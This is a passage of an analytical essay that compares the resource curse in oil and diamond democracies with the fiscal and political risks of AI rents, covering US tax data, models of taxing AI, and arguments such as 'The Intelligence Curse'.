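The three countries match on few rows of the table. Heavy taxation can't be necessary for democracy to survive, because Botswana's has survived without it. Careful saving can't be necessary either, because Trinidad has stayed democratic while borrowing through its decline, much as Venezuela did. Regular changes of government aren't necessary, since Botswana has had only one, though this also makes its democracy the least tested of the three. Taxes and saving may matter more for how well a democracy works than for whether it lasts, since Norway scores far above the other two on V-Dem's index.

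All three countries are small, and small states are more often democratic than large ones. But Equatorial Guinea and Kuwait are small too, so size gives little protection by itself. Resource abundance also differs from resource dependence. Norway's government earns several times more per person from petroleum than Trinidad and Tobago's, but it relies on resource income the least of the three.

### Did good institutions prevent the curse?

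The argument works best when someone can identify the good institutions before seeing the result, which is easy for Norway but not for Botswana or Trinidad and Tobago. By 1974, just after the oil price rose, Venezuela's governing party had lost each of the last two elections and handed over power. Trinidad had had a mutiny and a parliament with only one party, and neither Trinidad nor Botswana had ever changed its governing party at an election. A careful observer would probably have thought democracy was more likely to last in Venezuela than in either of them. Many scholars at the time treated Venezuela as a model democracy, and a study of successful oil democracies written in 1985 might well have included it.

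Norway, Botswana and Trinidad and Tobago were chosen because their democracies lasted, so any feature they share will look like a cause, even if failed democracies had it too. They should be compared with those failures and also with countries that lack resource wealth. Sweden and Denmark stayed democratic without much oil, and so did Barbados and Jamaica, so Norway and Trinidad may have done no better than their neighbours. Botswana's success does need an explanation, because most of the African countries that began independence in the 1960s with competitive elections soon lost them. Diamonds evidently did not prevent that success, and Dunning would say that they helped.

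The survival of democracy in these three countries is weak evidence about whether resource wealth endangers it. Wiens and colleagues put the yearly risk of breakdown for a typical democracy at about 1 per cent, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. Among four such democracies, the chance of at most one breakdown is about 48 per cent. The record of Norway, Botswana, Trinidad and Venezuela, where only Venezuela's democracy broke down, is therefore roughly what one would expect if resources made no difference. But if resources doubled the risk to 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of a record this good. The calculation is rough, since the real risks varied widely, from almost none in Norway to high in Botswana in the 1970s.

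Comparing the survivors with Venezuela suggests two more specific explanations, the first of which concerns the opposition. When resource revenue fell, voters in Trinidad in 1986 and Botswana in 2024 could turn to parties that did not share the blame. Venezuela's two main parties had taken turns in office during the boom and the bust, so voters who wanted a change had to look outside the established parties. If this is right, long one-party rule made governments in Trinidad and Botswana less accountable but also left voters with an opposition they could elect.

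The way leaders hold office may also help explain why democracy lasted. In all three countries, the head of government needs majority support in parliament. Norway's prime minister Kåre Willoch fell in 1986 when he lost his, and Trinidad and Tobago's government had to call an early election in 2001 after three of its members broke away. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Evo Morales in Bolivia each had a personal mandate from voters and used it against the legislature. This difference fits the resource cases better than the amount of resource revenue does, but Latin America also had a history of coups and weak courts, which could explain both the presidents' conflicts with legislatures and how those conflicts ended. Parliamentary systems can also fail to protect democracy. Viktor Orbán used his majority after 2010 to remove limits on his own power in Hungary, which has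 little oil.

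## Could AI free a democratic government from dependence on its citizens' taxes?

Norway's parliament could stop taxing the mainland economy and live off its fund for about ten years, but governments without large resource rents could not. Some economists think artificial intelligence (AI) could change that by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. The owners of the AI systems would receive the income from that work, and the part above the cost of building and running the systems would be AI rents. A government that collected enough of these rents might no longer need taxes from ordinary citizens.

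### What the US government lives on now

The United States has the largest AI companies of any democracy, but its government still gets most of its tax revenue from labour. The share is about three quarters of federal tax revenue, according to a US Congress report quoted in Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank*. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a RAND study, puts it at 84 per cent for 2024. That figure includes all individual income tax, even the part that falls on dividends, capital gains and business income, so the lower figure is probably closer to the true share.

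Companies pay very little of the US government's total revenue. In the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, the government collected 3,320 billion dollars, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Individual income taxes supplied 1,760 billion, payroll taxes 1,071 billion and corporate income taxes 197 billion, or 6 per cent. Corporate tax receipts were 23 per cent lower than a year before, partly because a 2025 law lets companies deduct more of their investment, as CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) explains. The companies building AI data centres invest enormous sums, so the AI boom probably reduces their tax bills for now.

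The US labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, is at a record low. It was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The official measure for businesses outside farming, which also counts the work of the self-employed, was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts that measure at 66.2 per cent in late 1960. Most of the fall came long before modern AI, so AI can't be its main cause.

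AI companies are still small compared with the US federal budget. The government took in a record 5.40 trillion dollars in the year to September 2026, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI systems run on, had sales of more than 200 billion dollars in its last full financial year, about 4 per cent of federal revenue. All of that money would cover about ten days of federal spending. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sells tens of billions of dollars of services a year but makes a loss, so it owes little tax on profits.

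### Losing one source of money and gaining another

AI could replace workers and eliminate the taxes on their wages, leaving the government short of money. The government could also gain a new source of income that most citizens do not supply. Writers on AI and taxes often treat these as one event, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose a government raises 75 from taxes on work and 25 from everything else. If AI reduces the revenue from work to 30 and nothing replaces the loss, the government has 55. It must then cut spending, borrow or find someone else to tax, and it depends more on its remaining taxpayers than before. If the revenue from work stays at 75 and AI brings in an extra 45, the government has 145 and is in a similar position to an oil exporter that collects rents on top of its ordinary taxes.

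A government would become fiscally independent of its citizens only if revenue from taxes on work fell and revenue from AI replaced it. For example, a government might raise 75 of its budget of 100 from taxes on work. If those taxes fell to 30 and AI brought in 45, the budget would still be 100, but workers who withheld a fifth of their taxes would cost the government 6 instead of 15. Most research on AI and public finance is about the fall in taxes on work, because finance ministries worry about running short.

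### How much can a government raise from work?

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study what happens to taxes if machines become able to do almost all valuable work. They describe two stages. In the first, human labour matters less and less, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes, such as building more AI.

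Taxes on work fail in the first stage. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output. If *s* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay, then:

revenue-maximizing tax rate = 1 / (1 + ε*s*)

most the tax can raise, as a share of output = *s* / (1 + ε*s*)

The tax can never raise more than workers' earnings, *s*, and a high rate also makes people work less. As capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, *s* approaches zero, and so does the most the tax can raise. The table assumes ε = 0.5, which means people who keep 10 per cent less of each dollar they earn work about 5 per cent less.

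| Labour share | Rate that raises the most | Most it can raise (% of output) | What a 30% tax raises (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46 | 18 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 | 15 |
| 30% | 87% | 26 | 9 |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 3 |
| 2% | 99% | 2 | 0.6 |

US taxes total about 25 per cent of GDP. At a labour share of 30 per cent, a tax on work could just cover that, but only by taking 87 per cent of every wage, which no government could do in practice. Even at a labour share of 50 per cent, the 80 per cent tax would leave output about a third lower than with no labour tax, and the model leaves out people who hide their income or move abroad. The last column is therefore a better guide to what would happen.

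These are shares of output, and output might grow enormously. If output is 100 and the labour share is 50 per cent, a 30 per cent tax on work raises 15. If AI triples output to 300 and cuts the labour share to 20 per cent, the same tax raises 18. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labour income could rise or fall in absolute terms. They argue that the falling share would still give governments a reason to look for other sources of revenue, because the owners of capital would be getting much richer than everyone else.

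### Taxing what people buy, then taxing the machines

For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as taking 20 per cent of their wages and of the wealth they started with, because someone with 100 to spend gets 80 of goods and pays 20 in tax. The tax therefore reaches the owners of AI companies whenever they spend their money. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace all US taxes.

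Everyone who shops pays a consumption tax, but if most people have no wages, much of the money they spend will come from the government. Someone who receives 20,000 dollars a year from the state and spends it all might pay 4,000 back in tax. If that person refused to pay, the government could send 16,000 instead. Citizens in this position still pay tax, but they have lost the power that taxpayers are supposed to have under the fiscal bargain. The government's net revenue comes from people who own capital.

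In an economy with no labour income, the ideal policy in Korinek and Lockwood's model is an extremely high consumption tax that funds equal transfers to everyone, so government payments determine how much each person can buy. They present this as a limiting case and note that evasion and administrative costs would rule it out. The model assumes that the government wants to maximize its citizens' welfare, but researchers who study the resource curse ask whether a government would still want that once it no longer needed its citizens' money.

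In the second stage, even a consumption tax fails, because much of the economy's output never reaches a human consumer. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government to someone harvesting a growing tree, who will have less to take later if they take too much now. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year.

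Suppose AI systems start a year with 100 of capital and end it with 120, after paying for their own activities. A 4 per cent tax takes 4.8 for people to consume and leaves 115.2 to grow, so the same tax raises 5.5 the next year. A 50 per cent tax takes 60 in the first year but only 36 in the second, because the capital shrinks. The best rate depends on the assumptions, and is about 11 per cent in a variant where people are less willing to wait for future gains. All versions assume that the government can collect the tax from whoever controls the AI systems.

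### Will the old tax base really shrink?

Price and Suresh simulated how US federal revenue would change if AI replaced all workers or 10 per cent of them. They varied whether those workers found new jobs, and whether AI companies charged monopoly prices or sold their services at cost. Revenue fell by more than profit taxes could make up.

If a few monopolists own the AI systems, most of the wages they replace become company profit. But the government taxes profits more lightly than wages, and Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to make up the lost revenue. If AI is cheap and companies compete, there may be no profit to tax either. Suppose a service that once cost 100 in wages now costs 5 in computing, and competition pushes the price down to 5. Customers save 95, but the government can no longer tax that money as wages or profit. Even if displaced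 workers eventually found similar jobs, the effect on the budget would resemble that of a recession.

A government can fund itself from AI only if someone keeps the price of AI well above its cost. If AI is cheap and widely available, there are few rents to collect, so the government loses its old source of revenue without gaining a new one.

In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, a study from Yale's Budget Lab, Iselin and Nunn (2026) are less pessimistic about the next few years. In their scenario of rapid AI growth, federal revenue is up to 216 billion dollars higher by 2030, only about 4 per cent of the 2026 total. The shift of income from workers to owners limits the gain, because the top federal tax rate is 37 per cent on labour income but 21 per cent on company profits and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's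 deficit problem*, 2026).

In principle, the gap between the rates is smaller than it looks. A company pays 21 in tax on 100 of profit. If its shareholders then sell their shares and pay the top rate on a gain of 79, they owe another 19, for a total of about 40. In practice, shareholders can put off selling for decades, and pension accounts and charities, which own many shares, pay little or no tax on them.

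The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that AI will cut labour's share of income enough to reduce tax revenue. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, it calculates that, if the economy kept growing, the labour share would have to fall from 57 per cent to about 52 per cent after one year, 47 after two or 21 after ten to bring revenue below its starting level of 4.7 trillion dollars. Because the share has fallen by only about 0.1 points a year since the 1950s, ITIF calls such a fall close to implausible. It expects displaced workers to move to new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology.

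This test is lenient because it compares future revenue with today's dollar amount. At the growth rate the foundation uses, the economy would be about 55 per cent larger after ten years, and so would many of the government's costs. If the labour share fell to 40 per cent by then, revenue would be about 6 trillion dollars, which would easily pass the test, but it would have dropped from about 17 per cent of GDP to 14 by the same method. However, the method underestimates revenue because it adds no tax on the profits that replace the lost wages.

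The foundation and RAND disagree more about what AI will do than about arithmetic. Price and Suresh calculate what would follow from mass displacement, while the foundation argues from history that it won't happen. The historical argument is stronger for the next few years than for a world in which machines can also do whatever new jobs appear. The official labour share fell from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 per cent in the second. At the foundation's average rate, that decline would take about nine years, but one quarter proves little and statisticians often revise these figures.

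If the foundation is right, AI will not make the government independent of its citizens, because the government will still rely on taxes on their wages.

### How much could AI pay?

Replacing all individual and payroll taxes would take about 4.5 trillion dollars a year. At the present corporate rate of 21 per cent, raising that much would require about 21.6 trillion dollars of taxable profit from AI, around two thirds of GDP. The table uses invented figures for an AI industry much more profitable than today's, and compares what the government could collect from it with federal receipts in 2026.

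| Source | Assumption | Yearly revenue | Share of 2026 receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits tax at today's rate | 21% of $1 trillion in AI profits | $210 billion | 3.9% |
| Profits tax at double the rate | 42% of the same profits | $420 billion | 7.8% |
| Tax on consumers' use of AI | 20% on $500 billion of spending | $100 billion | 1.9% |
| Small public stake | 5% of the firms, which pay out half their profits | $25 billion | 0.5% |
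| Large public stake | 50% of the same firms | $250 billion | 4.6% |
| Share of chip exports | 25% of $50 billion in sales | $12.5 billion | 0.2% |

None of these would come close to replacing ordinary taxes unless AI took over a large part of the economy. They differ more in whom the government would depend on.

### Taxing a few companies

A profits tax on AI companies needs no new law because it already exists. Economists also like taxing rents, the profits a company earns beyond what it needs to stay in business, because the company will keep operating even if those profits are taxed heavily. Korinek and Lockwood warn that it is hard to tell rents from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

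A government that relied on this tax would depend on the few firms that paid it. No single taxpayer can threaten a government that has more than 100 million of them. But if three companies supplied half of federal revenue equally, each would pay a sixth of the total, about 900 billion dollars, and the president would have to listen to them. This is close to the original fiscal bargain, and any concessions would go to the companies' owners.

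How much those owners could demand would depend on whether they could leave, as with the merchants in Bates and Lien's model. A company can copy an AI model to another country in hours, and Price and Suresh note that firms already avoid tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. But data centres and power stations take years to build and can't be moved.

The government could also put pressure on the firms. AI companies need electricity, permits, government contracts and permission to export, so a president could threaten three firms far more easily than millions of households. Voters would then have to worry both that the firms might control the government and that an elected leader might control the firms and use their money as Chávez used the state oil company's.

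### Taxing tokens and computers

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. A token tax would add to that price, while a compute tax would fall on the computers that run the models. Korinek and Lockwood treat both as proposals. They favour token taxes in the first stage if only final consumers pay them. They would leave compute taxes mostly to the second stage, because taxing a company's machines discourages it from building more.

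Most of the money from a consumer token tax would come from ordinary citizens who use AI, so the government would depend on them much as it does with VAT. Like VAT, the tax would be included in the price and easy to overlook, so it might do little to make people watch the government. A compute tax would make the government depend on the owners of data centres, who are few and bargain in their own interest.

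### Public stakes and wealth funds

The US government already owns shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, largely with grants it had already promised the company, and became its largest shareholder. It now has stakes in 40 companies in fields such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Klaassen calls these purchases bids for control because the companies did not need rescuing and the government has no plan to sell. In July the Commerce Department planned to require equity from seven more companies in return for federal funding, according to *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026).

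OpenAI suggested donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity to start a public wealth fund that would share the returns from AI with citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Talks were at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each of the largest AI companies, and some Republicans have tried to write into law the government's power to take equity stakes, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes both ideas.

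A government that relied on dividends from AI companies would depend on the companies' managers, who decide how much to pay out, and on the stock market if it sold shares. It would also have a reason to protect the companies from competition, lawsuits and safety rules that might cut their profits. Korinek and Lockwood still recommend that governments prepare for AI by setting up public investment funds, because a fund pays out most if AI companies become very rich and can do so without discouraging investment.

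Who controls the fund matters as much as its size. If the fund pays its income directly to citizens, as Alaska's does in part, the government gains no new money to spend. If the income goes to the treasury and the legislature must vote to spend it, as in Norway, lawmakers keep control of the budget. A fund that the president can spend without the legislature's approval, as Chávez did with Fonden, is more dangerous. The Intel purchase is a warning because the administration turned money that Congress had approved as grants into an ownership stake.

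### Charging for permission to export

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. That December, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could also sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government got 25 per cent. In a May commentary, the Cato Institute (2026) criticized the executive branch for "trading export permissions for revenue" and argued that presidents have too much discretion over individual companies.

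This channel requires the least from American citizens. The money comes from foreign buyers through one or two companies, so the government depends on those companies and on China's willingness to buy. China's government weakened the first arrangement within weeks by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which makes the legal basis of the fees doubtful, and the president agreed to them without a vote in Congress. The sums are small, but a larger version would give the government money that Congress had not approved and could not easily withhold.

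### AI that the state owns

Price and Suresh list nationalization as one way to manage windfall profits if a few firms come to own the AI that replaces workers. A state that owned such systems could sell their services or use them to produce what it needs. In Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model, which also covers this case, a government that served its citizens well would spend about 4 per cent of the systems' resources on them each year and reinvest the rest.

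No democratic government funds itself from an AI model it owns. Swiss public universities released a language model called Apertus in 2025, but anyone can download it free, so it earns the state no significant income. A government with a profitable model would still depend on chip suppliers, power companies and the engineers who run the systems, and on the systems following instructions. It would need almost nothing from other citizens, though they might depend on it for their incomes. State ownership of a profitable model is therefore the channel that comes closest to full fiscal independence, and who controls the systems would matter more than any tax law.

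### Needing less money

AI could also free a government from dependence on its taxpayers by making government cheaper. In the United States the savings would be limited, because most federal spending goes on payments rather than officials' wages, and software can do little to reduce interest or pensions. Interest on the debt alone cost 1.36 trillion dollars in the 2026 fiscal year, 18 per cent of all spending. Only Social Security pensions and the two big health programmes cost more.

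Under US law, retirees' pensions rise with prices, not wages, so if AI makes the economy grow faster, pension spending shrinks relative to GDP. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* gives this as one of two reasons AI-led growth would reduce federal spending as a share of the economy, but it still projects that debt would rise considerably.

Automating administration could matter politically even if it saved little money. Governments need the cooperation of tax inspectors, clerks, police and soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order or tell a newspaper about it. If AI did their work, the government would depend instead on the companies that supply and maintain the systems. Budget figures would not show the loss of this check, because the salaries of a few thousand officials who might refuse are a very small part of public spending.

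### Democracies without a leading AI company

The leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so most democracies could lose their old tax base without gaining a new one. Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 22 per cent, and a local firm replaces a worker who costs it 100 with an American AI service. The country loses 40 in tax on that worker's wages, and taxing the firm's extra profit recovers less than 22, because the firm has to pay for the service.

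| Price of the AI service | Tax on the worker's wage, now lost | Tax on the firm's extra profit | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 17.6 | −22.4 |
| 90 | 40 | 2.2 | −37.8 |

When the service costs 90, most of the old wage leaves the country, and any tax on the AI company's profit goes mainly to the United States. Monopoly prices might therefore make the American government richer, but they would do the most harm to its allies' budgets. When the service costs 20, competitors will probably buy it too and pass some of the savings on to customers, and the country can tax that money when customers spend it. The country also loses less revenue if the worker finds another job.

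Countries in this position can get a share of AI rents by buying stock in the companies, as Norway's fund does, but few have savings on that scale. They can also tax sales to their own residents. France introduced a tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2019, Britain followed in 2020, and a tax on AI services could work the same way. Canada had a similar tax but dropped it in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks because of it.

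## How far does the resource evidence carry over to AI wealth?

Several writers expect AI to make governments much less dependent on their citizens, and point to oil states as a warning of what would follow. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, makes the argument most fully. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the state as part of a wider argument about the economy and culture.

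### The argument from oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or revolting. A government that relies on taxing its citizens gains from good schools and roads, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job a person can do, would remove this gain, because the state would tax the companies that own the AI and educating a child would no longer bring in revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments to cut spending on people, who would then lack the economic power to object.

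"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that AI wealth will produce a stronger curse than natural resources do. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, but AI and robots could do those jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives exporters a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit ways of keeping a state working in people's interest, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because states need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They suspect the implicit influence matters more and is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a state without it. In their milder scenario, elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law is. A yes-or-no measure of democracy would record no change in such a country.

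The argument has three steps: AI does most of the work, the income goes to the state and a few companies, and the government then neglects its citizens. Research on natural resources can test only the last step.

### Were the warning cases democracies?

Drago and Laine do discuss Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil. They count it as a rentier state that escaped the curse "through excellent governance alone", and cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They warn that few countries can copy Norway, quoting Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the Norwegian finance ministry, on the stable democracy, honest officials and active press it had before the oil. They add that 2024 was the 19th consecutive year of declining freedom worldwide.

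The warning from the resource evidence fits a poor dictatorship that finds oil better than it fits the United States, which had elections, courts and a tax office long before it had AI companies. For a country like the United States, the main concern is whether those institutions will still be strong when the AI rents arrive.

Drago and Laine also propose a warning sign: the curse is taking hold when a country's revenue looks more like that of Norway, the Democratic Republic of Congo or Saudi Arabia than like the OECD average. Resources supply about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, a third in Congo and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022. But Norway and Congo have almost the same share, so the sign cannot distinguish one of the world's best-governed countries from one of its worst.

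Most of Drago and Laine's evidence that rents lead to neglect comes from dictatorships, and even among dictatorships the results differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to the threat of revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes token taxes, overlooks this variation when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

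In their section on the state, Kulveit and colleagues treat rentier states as one group and don't ask which were democracies before the rents began. They therefore give established institutions too little credit when they discuss taxes. Their concern about soldiers and officials does not depend on the comparison with oil.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, separates the reasons democracies arose from the reasons they lasted. Rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies, war taxes and educated workers. Democracies then lasted because they tended to grow faster, win more wars and make better decisions than dictatorships. If AI helped dictators process information and fight without mass armies, democracies could also lose these advantages. This partly answers the objection that a parliament can outlive the need for taxes that created it. Evidence from oil states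 can't test whether AI would have this effect, because oil never changed which kind of government was more competitive worldwide.

### Oil and AI compared

| | Oil and minerals | AI | Effect on the danger to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Often weak when the rents arrived | Mostly older than the rents in rich democracies | Lower |
| Competition | Nobody can create another cheap oil field | Rivals can build similar models | Lower |
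| Ownership | Mostly the state since the 1970s | Mostly private companies | Lower, unless the state takes control |
| Upkeep | A field can produce for decades | Chips and models soon become outdated | Lower |
| Size | 7.3% of GDP on average in Norway | Could be many times larger | Higher |
| Other jobs | Most citizens still work | Many may not | Higher |
| Officials | Rents pay them | AI could replace them | Higher |

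Resource studies mostly found harm where institutions were weak. Oil and minerals reduced the share of taxes that came from income only in countries with almost no limits on the executive, and oil royalties helped Brazilian mayors only where towns collected little tax. This is good evidence about AI rents worth a few per cent of GDP, but much weaker evidence about larger ones, because the democracies in these studies had modest rents. Venezuela's experience suggests that four decades of elections may not protect a country if few people will defend its courts and legislature.

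Competition could prevent large AI rents from appearing. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an extreme case in which a few companies come to control much of the world economy, and notes that this depends on how costly it is for rivals to catch up. But Carvalho also argues that AI would break the mutual dependence between elites and workers whether or not rivals could easily catch up. Under competition, citizens could therefore be left without jobs while the government collected no rents. Oil exporters are a poor guide to that situation because they did have rents.

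The resource evidence supports the idea that private ownership limits a leader's power. Oil began to help dictators stay in power only after governments nationalized it, and no president of Peru, where private companies owned the mines, gained as much power as Correa did in Ecuador or Morales did in Bolivia. To take a large share of private AI companies' profits, a US president would normally need Congress to pass a tax law.

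That protection may not last, since the US government already owns stakes in technology companies. Carvalho expects national security concerns to turn the leading AI companies into partnerships with the state. The companies' owners may also gain political power. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a paper by political economists, argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased the industry's interest in regulatory capture, or influence over its regulators. The paper concludes that AI may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt a set of policies. It also finds that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, so the size of the strain is uncertain.

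Forty years ago, many people expected that privatizing state companies and opening markets would push dictatorships towards democracy, because citizens would depend less on the state for jobs and credit (Fortune, 2026). This did not reliably happen. The lesson is mainly about dictatorships, but it suggests that taking wealth away from the state does not by itself give ordinary people power.

Private ownership of AI could also remove a protection that oil may have given democracy. In Dunning's theory, oil money lets the majority help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to support a coup. AI profits would belong to the rich, so a government would have to tax the rich to share those profits, and they would have more to gain from resisting.

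AI income also needs constant investment. If a government drained AI companies to pay its supporters, the companies would fall behind their rivals within a few years, whereas Chávez could take money from Venezuela's state oil company for about a decade before the economy collapsed. A government that understood this would have a reason for restraint, but it would need to satisfy engineers, investors and chip makers rather than voters.

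The possible size of AI rents is more worrying. Timor-Leste is the closest test of large rents in a democracy, since oil income has averaged about 40 per cent of its GDP and rival parties have still handed over power peacefully. But it is one small country, and its oil money is running out. In Caselli and Tesei's threshold model, rents have no effect until they are large enough to make trying to stay in office worthwhile. If that is right, the good record of democracies with small rents does not show that larger ones are safe.

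More revenue need not make governments independent of their citizens, though. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI could enlarge the tax base, letting governments collect more and spend more on public services without raising tax rates. If people still earned good wages, much of that revenue would come from their taxes, and the comparison with oil would not apply.

### What if citizens are no longer needed at work?

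The most important difference between AI and oil is that AI could replace most workers. The oil industry employs few people, but most Norwegians still work, and their taxes pay for most public services. Even in Venezuela, where people paid little tax, a strike in late 2002 helped cut GDP by about a quarter. The strikers lost, but they caused a crisis that Chávez had to survive. Oil made his government less dependent on citizens' taxes, but it still needed their work. Full automation would remove both kinds of dependence, and no resource study has measured the result. Evidence from oil therefore probably understates the danger to democracy if AI replaces most workers.

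Holmes (2026), in *The AI curse*, argues that AI could weaken democracy merely by making elites need people less, even if people were still useful. Holmes writes that every sanction citizens have "presupposes someone who needs what you can withhold". For now, people can withhold permission to build data centres, which need land, water and electricity. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. But a determined government could take the land by compulsory purchase, override local planning rules or use emergency powers over the electricity grid.

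Retired people are a partial counterexample. They produce little for the market, yet pensions and health care, much of it for older people, are among the largest items in the US federal budget. They vote in large numbers, which suggests that votes can bring influence without economic power. However, workers pay for these programmes and expect to need them later, and they would not be a majority in a country where most adults had no work.

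Oil money can pay soldiers and police, but they can still refuse orders. In Bolivia in 2019, Evo Morales's attempt to stay in office ended when police mutinied and the head of the armed forces suggested he resign. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that relies on human security forces cannot mistreat the population they come from too badly, and that individual officers can decline to act. AI could weaken both limits by replacing the officers, and could help a government predict and stop protests.

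The threat of popular revolt seems to be a weaker check than officials who can refuse to carry out illegal orders, and AI might replace those officials. Von Knebel finds little correlation between how well armed a population is and whether it has a democracy. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

### Is AI really like an oil field?

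Some critics say that the owners of AI could not settle down as rentiers, because an oil field keeps roughly the same value whatever its owner does, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. Drago and Laine's argument requires only that the income flow without ordinary people's work. A company that spends all its profits on the next model has as little use for workers as one that pays its profits out to shareholders. But the objection is strong against the claim that governments would grow rich, because profits spent on competition are not available to tax.

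A reader of the forum edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that full automation would not produce a stable rentier state. The reader argued that AI able to do every job could also do the work of companies that can make weapons, and expected developers to lose control of such systems before mass unemployment became the main problem. Drago and Laine replied that they do not assume progress will stop at human level, and that jobs would not come back if AI became even more capable. They described the curse as a pressure that could operate in many futures. That makes their argument harder to refute, but it also means that rentier states, which lasted for decades, are more useful for illustrating the pressure than for predicting what AI would lead to.

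Another reader thought the economic effects were too slow to matter much, and expected coups, propaganda or lobbying with AI to threaten democracy first. The reply was that economic pressure works faster when technology changes faster, and that it often has little visible effect until a crisis. Leaders can also anticipate these changes and act early, and coups and lobbying would become easier as citizens lost their economic role. The resource cases offer some evidence that leaders act early, since Guyana's government clung to power when its oil income had barely begun. But Chávez, Correa and Morales did much of their damage through constituent assemblies and court appointments, which suggests that political opportunity matters as much as money.

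Critics also doubt the resource curse itself, since Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for oil policy to explain the gap between them. Drago and Laine answered by citing Karl's book on Venezuela and other oil exporters. But Karl's theory makes an exception for countries that built a capable state before the export industry arrived, as most rich democracies did. Her book therefore supports Drago and Laine's general claim about incentives more than their fear for established democracies.

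Voters could also resist before they lost their economic power. The economist Tyler Cowen expects significant popular resistance to automation, according to Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. How much this helps depends on how long voters keep that power. Drago and Laine thought in 2025 that people would keep an important economic role for at least a few years, partly because AI then seemed almost seven years away from reliably completing month-long software tasks, though progress has been faster since.

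### Do the proposed safeguards fit the evidence?

**Keeping broad taxes.** *Position* argues that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Alaska's experience supports acting early, because the state has not managed to bring back the income tax it abolished in 1980. Colombian towns also improved schools and water more with property tax than with oil royalties, and people in several experiments punished misuse more readily after paying a tax. Other evidence is less encouraging:

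- Citizens in Ghana and Uganda were about as willing to demand scrutiny of oil money as of taxes.
- Botswana stayed democratic with light taxes.
- Venezuelans paid more tax under Chávez than they had in the 1970s, but this did not stop him.

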